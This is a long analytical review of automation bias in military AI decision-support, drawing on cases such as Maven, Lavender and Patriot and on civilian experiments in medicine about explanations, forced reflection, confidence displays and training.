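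The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the services had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. One leaked case is not enough to estimate how often such errors occur. The stakes may also have made this report unusually likely to get a second look, since boarding a Chinese ship was a single, dramatic operation, while the school at Minab was one entry among more than a thousand.

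### Lavender

The most detailed claims about officers accepting a machine's targets almost automatically come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people.

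According to these officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand and finding that about 90 percent were correct. Some officers then spent around 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

This check could catch very few of the system's mistakes. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. Confirming that a target is male catches an error only when the system has marked a woman, so most wrongly marked men would pass. The officers' approval would therefore have left accuracy close to the system's 90 percent.

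The Israeli military denied this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law.

Later that month, *The Guardian* described a recording that seems to conflict with part of the denial. In a 2023 talk, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, explained how his team had used machine learning to find members of Hamas during the 2021 fighting. He also said that people, not the software, made the decisions. The recording is strong evidence that the military had a tool that predicted who was a militant, but it does not support the claim about 20-second reviews, which still depends on the officers' testimony.

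Automation bias is plausible here too, though the officers' account describes something slightly different. If commanders knew that about one name in ten was wrong and told staff to go ahead with minimal checks, they were knowingly accepting those mistakes rather than misjudging the machine's accuracy. Training officers to be more sceptical would then do little, because 20 seconds leaves them no time to act on their doubts. If instead the officers had enough time but stopped checking because Lavender was usually right, the case would be much closer to what researchers have measured in doctors. Only records of individual reviews could distinguish between these explanations.

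### Somalia before and after Maven

The other cases concern single errors or disputed accounts of how officers worked. Shabibi's study for Airwars, published with *The Intercept* in November 2026, instead examines whether civilian harm changed after US special forces in Somalia began using Maven's algorithms in December 2017, a date taken from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased afterwards and that there is no evidence that AI reduced it.

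The second finding is more useful, because supporters of military AI often argue that it will make strikes more precise, and a large improvement should show up in the casualty record. The first finding has the same weakness as the Polish colonoscopy study, because Maven was not the only change. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for American strikes in parts of Somalia, which alone could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths.

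Counting harm per strike instead of total harm would help only in part. If AI lets an army carry out three times as many strikes while halving the share that hit civilians, the number of strikes that hit civilians still rises by half. Maven would then look harmful by the total and beneficial by the rate, and both results would be correct because they measure different things. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, which suggests that the number of strikes deserves at least as much attention as their accuracy.

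Shabibi also notes that the US military keeps secret which strikes used Maven's algorithms, so outsiders cannot compare them with similar strikes in the same months that did not. A military could get a better answer by introducing a new tool in some units before others, as the American veterans' hospitals did with colonoscopy software. The study does not support a claim of automation bias, because it measures casualties, not how people responded to a machine's advice.

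One incident in the same investigation shows more about an individual decision. In October 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. He said all three were civilians on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

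If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people inside as a threat. Nothing in the account indicates that Maven made that judgment or that the commander thought it had, so the account doesn't support automation bias as an explanation. The detection still contributed to the outcome, because without it the commander might never have known about the vehicle. Software that finds more objects gives people more decisions to make, and where civilian vehicles far outnumber hostile ones, most of the extra objects will be harmless.

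## How does a battlefield differ from a hospital or a bank?

Several of these wartime failures resemble failures in hospitals and banks, but the errors may not be equally common or have the same remedies. The political scientist Jon Lindsay makes the fullest case against using commercial experience as a guide. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he considers eight conditions that Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell proposed for automating a task well with machine learning, including plentiful data, clear feedback and slow change. He argues that war makes almost all of them hard to meet. The main exception is tolerance for error, because commanders accept that some bombs will miss.

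One of the eight conditions, which excludes tasks that need long chains of reasoning, is out of date. An AI model won a gold medal at an international programming contest in September 2025, as Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. More importantly, Lindsay's argument is about how well AI will work in war, while the civilian evidence is mostly about how people respond when AI is wrong. If AI makes more mistakes in war than in commerce, its users will have more to catch, so evidence on why people miss them becomes more relevant. Several of the conditions also affect how well people can judge a machine's advice.

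### Learning from results

A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, and a hospital can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy. People need results like these to learn when to trust a system. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that expert intuition becomes reliable only where the environment offers dependable cues and people have enough opportunity to learn them. They cite a review that found real expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour. An officer checking whether an image shows a tank will therefore probably find it easier to catch a machine's error than one checking a forecast of what the tank's crew will do.

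In war, people often learn late, or never, whether a decision was right. *Military Operations* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, urged the Pentagon to fix continuing problems with battle damage assessment, the work of finding out what a strike has hit and destroyed. Results can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who felt patients' tongues to predict which of them would develop typhoid. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. An army that recorded everyone killed in its strikes as a fighter would have the same problem, because its records would make every choice of target look correct.

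Poor feedback probably worsens over-reliance on a bad system and prolongs distrust of a good one. This is an inference, but it fits a tentative finding from civilian research that people and machines do better together when people learn how their decisions turned out.

Rare events are even harder to learn from. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in Iraq in 2003. If a crew saw a system handle that many cases without a mistake, it still could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate as high as 28 percent. The crew would need about 300 successes in a row to rule out a rate above 1 percent. Decisions to go to war are the extreme case. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, point out that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so nobody can show that advice to start a war was wrong. By contrast, they write, decisions about using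 force during a war are far more numerous, and armed forces rehearse and steadily improve them.

The war in Ukraine shows that some military tasks produce plenty of feedback. According to Ukraine's president, drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in a single year, and each strike was recorded. But the records also help determine how many points units receive to exchange for equipment, which gives units a reason to present their hits favourably. A video of a drone hitting a vehicle also may not show who was inside.

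### Deception and changing conditions

Banks, unlike radiologists looking for tumours, face opponents who try to fool them. Cybercriminals already attack financial firms with poisoned data, which is data altered to make an algorithm give wrong results. CSIS's *Help Wanted* argues that armed forces should expect the same. Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) predicts that when AI becomes good at solving a problem, a capable opponent will try to change the problem.

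Suppose software correctly identifies 95 percent of ordinary objects but only 20 percent of one kind of decoy. If 2 percent of the objects it examines are decoys, it is right 93.5 percent of the time. If the enemy discovers the weakness and raises the share of decoys to 40 percent, accuracy falls to 65 percent, even though the software hasn't changed. People used to a reliable system would probably act on many of the new mistakes.

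Human review would help little if decoys fooled the reviewer as well as the AI. It would help more if the reviewer had another source of information, such as intercepted radio traffic. An enemy could also create alert fatigue on purpose by setting off false alarms until crews stopped responding.

These effects are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. As far as the public record shows, enemy deception caused none of the military failures described above. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, warns that armed forces often lack the data to avoid surprise, partly because of corrupted data and spoofing, but this is an argument, not a measurement of how users respond.

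Conditions also change without anyone intending to deceive. In distribution shift, new cases come to differ from those a system was trained or tested on. The problem is familiar in medicine, where Epic's sepsis model performed differently from one health system to another. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system could give a confident wrong answer on an unfamiliar case, and how a busy clinician who relies on it too much could stop considering alternatives.

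War probably makes such shifts larger and more frequent. Even bad weather cut Maven's reported accuracy by more than half. CSIS gives the example of software trained on Russian tanks to recognise the enemy's, in an operation where a member of the American coalition also uses Russian tanks. The software could recognise every tank model correctly and still mistake an ally's tank for an enemy's. A soldier who knew about the ally's tanks could catch that error without being any better than the software at recognising tanks.

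The length of a war determines whether anyone can correct a system in time. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas's objections to the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Parnas wrote that military software became reliable because programmers repaired it in the field, sometimes travelling to ships by helicopter. A missile-defence battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for this, and the enemy could change its weapons on the day of the attack.

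A long war gives militaries time to collect data. In March 2026, Ukraine gave allies access to more than two million hours of combat drone footage, and it adds over five terabytes a day (Ritters, 2026, *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*). Britain is considering using Ukrainian data for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). The data should help keep systems current in Ukraine but may be less useful in a war with different terrain, weapons and opponents.

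### Time and the cost of waiting

The evidence on time pressure is better. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that heavy workloads, complicated tasks and limited time make automation bias more likely in medicine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that operators become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Both findings probably apply to air defence crews, who may have about a minute to decide.

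Many military decisions are slow. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the American process for planning air missions takes 72 hours, and suggests that AI could shorten it. It also reports that in 2022, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. A cut that large leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake. When the target is a fixed building, commanders largely set the deadline themselves, so they can use some of the time and staff they save for checking.

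How sure a person should be before acting depends on what waiting would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a threat or target is real, *M* the harm from failing to act against a real one, and *F* the harm from acting against a false one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose an incoming missile would kill ten people and a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft would kill two. If the rule is to minimise expected harm, the crew should fire when the warning is more than 17 percent likely to be right. Now suppose that delaying a strike on a fixed base by a day would do one-hundredth as much harm as hitting a school by mistake. Under the same rule, the commander should be more than 99 percent sure before striking. The numbers are invented, and the rule ignores the law and treats all deaths as equivalent.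 Still, it explains why acting on a doubtful warning can be sensible in air defence and reckless in a planned strike, even if the person relies on the machine to the same degree.

Fast-spreading errors should also be harder to contain in air defence than in finance, because stopping is less often safe. Armed forces can sometimes make waiting safer. Brookings describes a proposal by the researcher Larry Lewis for "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed vehicle moves closer to check whether a threat is real. If it is, the force may lose a machine instead of a crew.

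### Who can investigate a failure?

Air-accident investigators and financial regulators publish detailed accounts of failures, but armed forces do so only sometimes, as they did after the Tornado and *Vincennes* shootdowns. Even Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who specialise in military decision support, acknowledge that classification limited their analysis of current systems.

Secrecy probably makes every kind of user error more likely to recur, although it does not bias a user towards any particular error at the moment of decision. It also distorts the evidence, because the public hears about disasters and leaked near misses but seldom about mistakes that a routine check caught.

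### Where armed forces have the advantage

Some of the differences favour the military. Kahn argues that armed forces could surpass the commercial sector in managing the risks of AI, because they have decades of experience with automated systems and unusual control over their users through testing, doctrine and training. She cites F/A-18 launches from aircraft carriers, during which the Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the best angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. A hospital would probably find it harder to stop doctors from overruling accurate software.

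Regular rehearsal should help troops keep their skills, since a commander can order a unit to practise without its software. Formal approval steps give a second person a chance to catch a mistake. A clear chain of command should settle in advance who may shut a system down, a question Knight Capital had not settled.

These are inferences about what armed forces could do, and their record is mixed. Patriot crews drilled often but learned little about ambiguous tracks. Repeated reviews left the Minab database entry unchanged. The West Point experiment could not show that training explained the cadets' lower error rate. A chain of command can also spread an error, because a bad rule or setting may apply to every unit at once.

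Much military work also resembles civilian work. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by how much data is available and how easily people can specify what they want. Logistics and administration usually have plentiful data and clear goals, so they suit automation. Intelligence and planning can have plentiful data but require difficult judgments, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people and machines to share this work. Targeting may have a clear goal but unreliable data, which makes automating it risky. Strategy and command have sparse data and require difficult judgments, so they suit people better.

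One use that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose is resupplying artillery units with ammunition, and their report includes an appendix on commercial delivery scheduling. They find that the main obstacle is getting the data, much of which is in PowerPoint slides and each unit's own spreadsheets. Civilian lessons about missing data and false alarms should apply almost directly to this work and to predicting when vehicles will need repair. Those lessons apply less well near the front, where an enemy can destroy a depot or attack a convoy.

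### Are soldiers too different from doctors?

Soldiers may differ from civilian users even when their tasks are similar. Soldiers train for specific jobs, and a mistake may kill them or their comrades, so they might be more careful than participants in a civilian experiment. Kahn and colleagues make a similar argument about West Point cadets, who have a strong incentive to learn to use such systems well because they can expect to use them in combat. But they also give reasons to expect more automation bias among officers, who may feel pressure to decide quickly, may be so aware of their own limits that they overrate the machine's abilities, and may know too little about AI to recognise its risks.

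The main reply is that trained professionals in many fields make the same kinds of mistakes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. More recently, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes it as a critical challenge in healthcare, law and public administration. High stakes do not reliably prevent such lapses either. The pilots of Air France 447 failed to pay enough attention to their instruments even though their own lives were at risk.

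Expertise does not make people immune to wrong advice, but this finding is little help in predicting how often soldiers will err. Resistance to wrong advice varied widely even among the radiologists in the mammography experiment, so an armed force should not assume that its error rates will match those of doctors. It can use civilian researchers' methods to measure errors among its own staff and systems.

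The last column of the table is mostly inference from the differences between civilian and military conditions.

| Failure pattern | Civilian evidence | Military evidence | Transfer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Strong. Experiments measured how often doctors and pilots followed wrong advice or missed problems | Limited. Cadets followed some wrong advice, and the cases from Iraq and Iran are suggestive | Time to check, knowledge of results, and how easily an enemy or a change in conditions can make a reliable system unreliable |
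| Ignored warnings | Strong that clinicians override many alerts, weaker that habit is the cause | Weak. Commanders reportedly bypassed database warnings before Minab, but did so deliberately | How many false alarms each person sees, and the cost of ignoring a true one |
| Loss of skill | Mixed. Detection fell in a Polish colonoscopy study but not clearly in Norwegian or Japanese ones | Very weak. Patriot crews mostly seem never to have acquired the skills | Whether units practise without the system, and how often they must work without it |
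| Fast-spreading errors | Strong that they happen, from detailed investigations of a few market failures | Weak. One disputed account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown describes an unintended automatic launch | How closely systems are linked, whether stopping is safe, and who has the authority to stop them |

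## Which changes to the design of a system help people catch its errors?

One way an armed force can reduce how often its staff follow a system's wrong advice is to change what the system shows them and when. A change helps if people reject more of the wrong advice and lose less by rejecting right advice. Several popular designs don't achieve this because they make people more willing, or less willing, to follow right and wrong advice alike.

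### Explanations

Designers have long hoped that if a system explains each recommendation, people will notice when its reasoning makes no sense. By 2020, several experiments had found that explanations improved decisions. But in nearly all of them, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised and would have done better alone, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have looked like an improvement.

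In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed that advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants who had the AI's help all saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI.

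On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88. Explanations made no significant difference on the book reviews or the logic questions either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations seemed to help people even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found those mistakes easy to spot.

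Explanations can increase agreement with wrong advice because each one argues for a single answer. Most reviews contain some words that support the wrong verdict, and highlighting them makes that verdict look better supported without drawing attention to the words on the other side. Many people also use explanations for purposes other than checking the AI's reasoning. In an analysis of written comments from participants who had seen explanations, 42 percent mentioned using them, but only 5 percent described using them for that. Another 9 percent used them to skim the text faster.

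Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that argued for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with doubtful recommendations less often, but their final accuracy, which also depends on whether they can find a better answer, did not improve significantly.

Romeo and Conti later reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to make decisions more accurate. Changing the length of the explanations does not reliably solve this problem. In one of the studies, with 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. In another study, complex explanations overloaded people.

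### Making people think before they accept

If people do not examine explanations, a designer can try to make them think harder. Doctors and pilots already use checklists and deliberate pauses for this purpose, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three similar methods on people who received advice from an AI. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. The AI was simulated and identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals.

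Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines these last three groups under "forced reflection".

| Result for picking the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
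| Followed the AI's wrong choice | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, although they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy across all meals barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the published averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 to 67 percent. Forced reflection therefore suits tasks in which following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one, such as a planned strike.

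Participants also liked these designs less and found them more complex. The more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. An organisation that chose software by user preference might therefore pick the version that misled users most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from these designs than others did on the full task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and its best substitute.

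The three methods did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. A 30-second wait would be far too long for an air defence crew with a minute to decide. Romeo and Conti report that people comply more when they see the machine's answer first, but that those who answer first can become complacent when the machine agrees with them.

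### A second look in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a related design on real patients. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. In 2024, its clinicians could click a button to have a language model comment on a visit. They did so in about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

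Penda's second version, AI Consult, runs automatically. Clinicians record their own findings, diagnosis and treatment, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model reviews each entry. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that clinicians can choose to open. A red warning appears in a pop-up window that clinicians must acknowledge before continuing, but unlike the hard blocks in banking, it lets them leave their decision unchanged.

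Small design details mattered. In early tests, warnings sometimes arrived after a clinician had explained the treatment to the patient, when it was awkward to change it. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians lost time waiting to see whether a warning would appear. To avoid alert fatigue, Penda also had to stop the software from issuing red warnings about minor gaps in a patient's history.

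Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits across the two groups. Outside physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated 5,666 of the records. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

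The pop-up window had little effect by itself. In the first month, clinicians who saw red warnings left only slightly fewer of the problems unresolved than clinicians whose warnings the software recorded but did not display. The gap widened only after Penda started coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues.

A randomised trial in the same clinics gave a less favourable result. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the reduction could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

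Experts again rated the AI group's records as better. These ratings may overstate the benefit of a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes, so treatment failure is the more convincing measure. However, failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

The trial also provides unusually good evidence of how people respond when a system makes them look again. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 percent. Clinicians had to acknowledge the warnings, but they followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel considered 72 percent of their responses unjustified. These clinicians were much more at risk of neglecting good advice than of accepting bad advice.

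### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure can help people decide which recommendations to doubt. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time in half its cases and 65 percent in the other half. A person working alone is right 75 percent of the time in both. If the display shows the system's accuracy for each half, the person can follow the machine in the first half and use their own judgment in the second, and will be right 85 percent of the time overall. If the display shows 95 percent for every case, the person has no reason to overrule the machine and will be right 80 percent of the time. Showing 80 percent for every case would be correct on average but would not help the person tell which cases to doubt.

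Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of showing people inaccurate confidence figures from an AI. In the first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

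When the AI's average stated confidence matched its accuracy, its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The gain was 7.2 points when its confidence was too high, because people accepted more wrong advice, and 6.5 points when it was too low, because they rejected more correct advice. Only 26 percent of people with the overconfident AI realised that its stated confidence was too high.

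In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 other people whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low, and showed them the right answers during practice. This time 74 percent of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. They accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, so the warning did not significantly improve their final accuracy. Correcting the AI's confidence figures is therefore better than warning people that they are wrong.

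Accurate confidence figures can also go out of date. Some of Bansal's participants said they followed the AI only when its confidence was above a cutoff, often between 80 and 100 percent. If the figures were ten points too high, someone with a cutoff of 85 percent would accept advice that was right only 75 percent of the time. A change in conditions or a new kind of decoy could cause such an error without any change in the display, so armed forces would need to keep comparing the displayed confidence with whatever results they can get from the field.

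### Showing sources

Language models can also show people where an answer came from. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tests this with 308 people, who chose between two answers to hard factual questions. The AI's answer was right half the time, and came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
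|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

The last column averages people's accuracy on right and wrong answers. Explanations made people agree more with both kinds of answer, as in Bansal's experiment, while sources alone made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Designers want the effect that sources had, but people still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, which helps explain the high rate.

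The best display also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time and people had responded in the same way, those who saw only sources would have been right 69 percent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation would have been right 74 percent of the time. A designer who tested the two displays on an unusually error-prone AI could choose the wrong display for a more accurate one.

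Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people were right 37 percent of the time if they had opened a source and 24 percent if they had not, though those who opened sources may have been more careful anyway. The sources were also real and mostly accurate. The doctors in Chanda's study, by contrast, were more likely to abandon a right answer when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one.

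### Checking has to be cheaper than redoing the work

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers a reason for many of these results. It argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification. Mazes are an exception, because checking a marked route is much quicker than finding one. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 731 people solving mazes, in which explanations could reduce over-reliance if they were easy to follow and the task was hard. Highlighting words in a review does not make checking quicker in the same way, because the reader still has to read the rest to know whether the highlighting is misleading.

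If checking an answer takes as long as working it out, the machine saves time only for people who do not check. Busy staff will tend to accept its answer, and anyone careful enough to check it might as well do the task themselves. Even a quick check can seem pointless when the machine is usually right. Suppose a system is wrong in one case out of 50, and a ten-minute check always reveals the mistake. Staff will find nothing in 49 of every 50 checks, and will spend more than eight hours checking for each error they find, although preventing the bombing of a school is well worth that time.

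This is a serious difficulty for software that merges many intelligence sources. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, weather, briefings, social media and military chat among the data such a system can combine. The 20 people who used Maven to do the work of 2,000 could not go back through all of that for every target, and if they tried, they would lose most of the labor savings.

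A practical design would show a reviewer the few pieces of information a recommendation depends on most, with the date and origin of each. It would also show which of them share an original source, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake a repeated error for independent confirmation. This kind of false confirmation occurred in 2003, when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile. At Minab, a reviewer who saw the date of the target intelligence beside a recent satellite image might have noticed the school within minutes.

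A short list may leave out the evidence against the software's recommendation, because the software chooses what to put on it. Including the strongest contrary item would help, although the list would take longer to read. Merging everything into a single score is probably worse. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 93 people selecting job candidates, in which those who saw one overall score spent less time checking than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. Their decisions were not significantly worse, however, and in the used-car experiment separate assessments made people follow wrong advice more often, so separate scores don't guarantee better judgment.

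### Using the machine only where it is reliable

Designers can also limit which cases the machine advises on. Suppose 70 percent of cases resemble those a system was trained on. The system is right in 98 percent of these cases and 71 percent of the rest, while a person is right in 85 percent of both. The machine alone would be right about 90 percent of the time. If it handled only the familiar cases and the person handled the others, they would be right about 94 percent of the time, and nobody would have to spot a wrong recommendation.

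The Swedish breast-screening trial is the best test of a similar idea, although its software directed radiologists' attention to riskier scans rather than withholding advice on difficult ones. CSET recommends an untested military version, in which commanders decide the circumstances in which their staff may use a decision-support system and adjust its settings as conditions change.

The arrangement works only if someone can tell in advance which cases are familiar, and an enemy has good reason to make unfamiliar cases look familiar, as a good decoy does. The display also has to distinguish between "no problem found" and "not assessed", or people may take the absence of a warning as reassurance and make omission errors. The cases left to people should be those they handle better than the machine, which the lending studies showed are not always the difficult ones.

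### What is known about military systems

Armed forces say more about who makes the decision than about what that person sees. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote US Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His statement describes a human in the loop but does not indicate whether that person has the time or information to catch a mistake.

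Two of the designs above have known military counterparts. The US Army's rule that Patriot crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode is a form of selective use. According to press reports, Maven has been able to flag old or inconsistent intelligence since Minab, which is a prompt for a second look. It is unclear whether staff must respond to a flag before they continue.

Less is known about whether Maven displays its confidence, traces recommendations to their sources or asks for the user's own answer first. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who have studied Maven directly, define this kind of software by six functions, such as taking in data, generating information for each user and automating the steps that carry out a decision. None of the three features is among the six, but a general definition leaves out many features, so Maven may have some or all of them. Public accounts of Maven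 also do not report how often its users reject right and wrong recommendations, so outsiders cannot judge whether any such feature works.

One of the six functions lets users build their own displays and rearrange the steps of their work, which could make better designs easier to introduce. A headquarters could require analysts to record their own judgments before they see the software's, or show the date of each source beside every target. But a hurried staff could also use this function to remove the dates or skip recording their judgments.

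## Can training teach people when to trust a machine?

An armed force that buys software from a contractor may have little say over what the software displays, but it controls how its staff train. The best evidence supports training in which people encounter a machine's mistakes and then learn the right answer. The evidence is weaker for courses that explain how AI works, although these are easier to give to thousands of people.

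### Teaching people how AI works

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

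Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group.

These averages understate the harm from a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations given to the second group were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound recommendations, the gap on the three cases with wrong ones would have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably even larger.

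The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of teaching. It can't show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. Two related trials, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited only physicians with AI training. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to give the same wrong advice to people who had taken it and people who had not.

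Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested a simple warning. They asked people to decide whether tissue samples showed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI advised them and repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. In the first experiment, telling people that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time protected them from its mistakes better than telling them that it was right 80 percent of the time, though the two statements mean the same thing.

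The warning gave only partial protection. In the third experiment, people who received it and worked with the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone. After 60 cases with the AI's advice, participants classified another 25 without it, and some still repeated the AI's characteristic mistake. The warning reduced this but did not eliminate it. A trainee who practises with a flawed system may therefore learn its errors along with the task.

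### Why seeing a failure works better than hearing about it

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, the Berlin psychologists Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared warnings with direct experience. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

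The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, half the students used an aid that missed two of ten faults, and they learned afterwards which ones. The others used an aid that made no mistakes. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been told about failures, 80 percent overlooked this fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures in training.

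*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used a similar simulation with 88 students, but this time the early failure was a wrong diagnosis. The table combines the two experiments.

| Failure experienced earlier | Later failure | Errors after a warning only | Errors after a warning and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | First missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed faults | Second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
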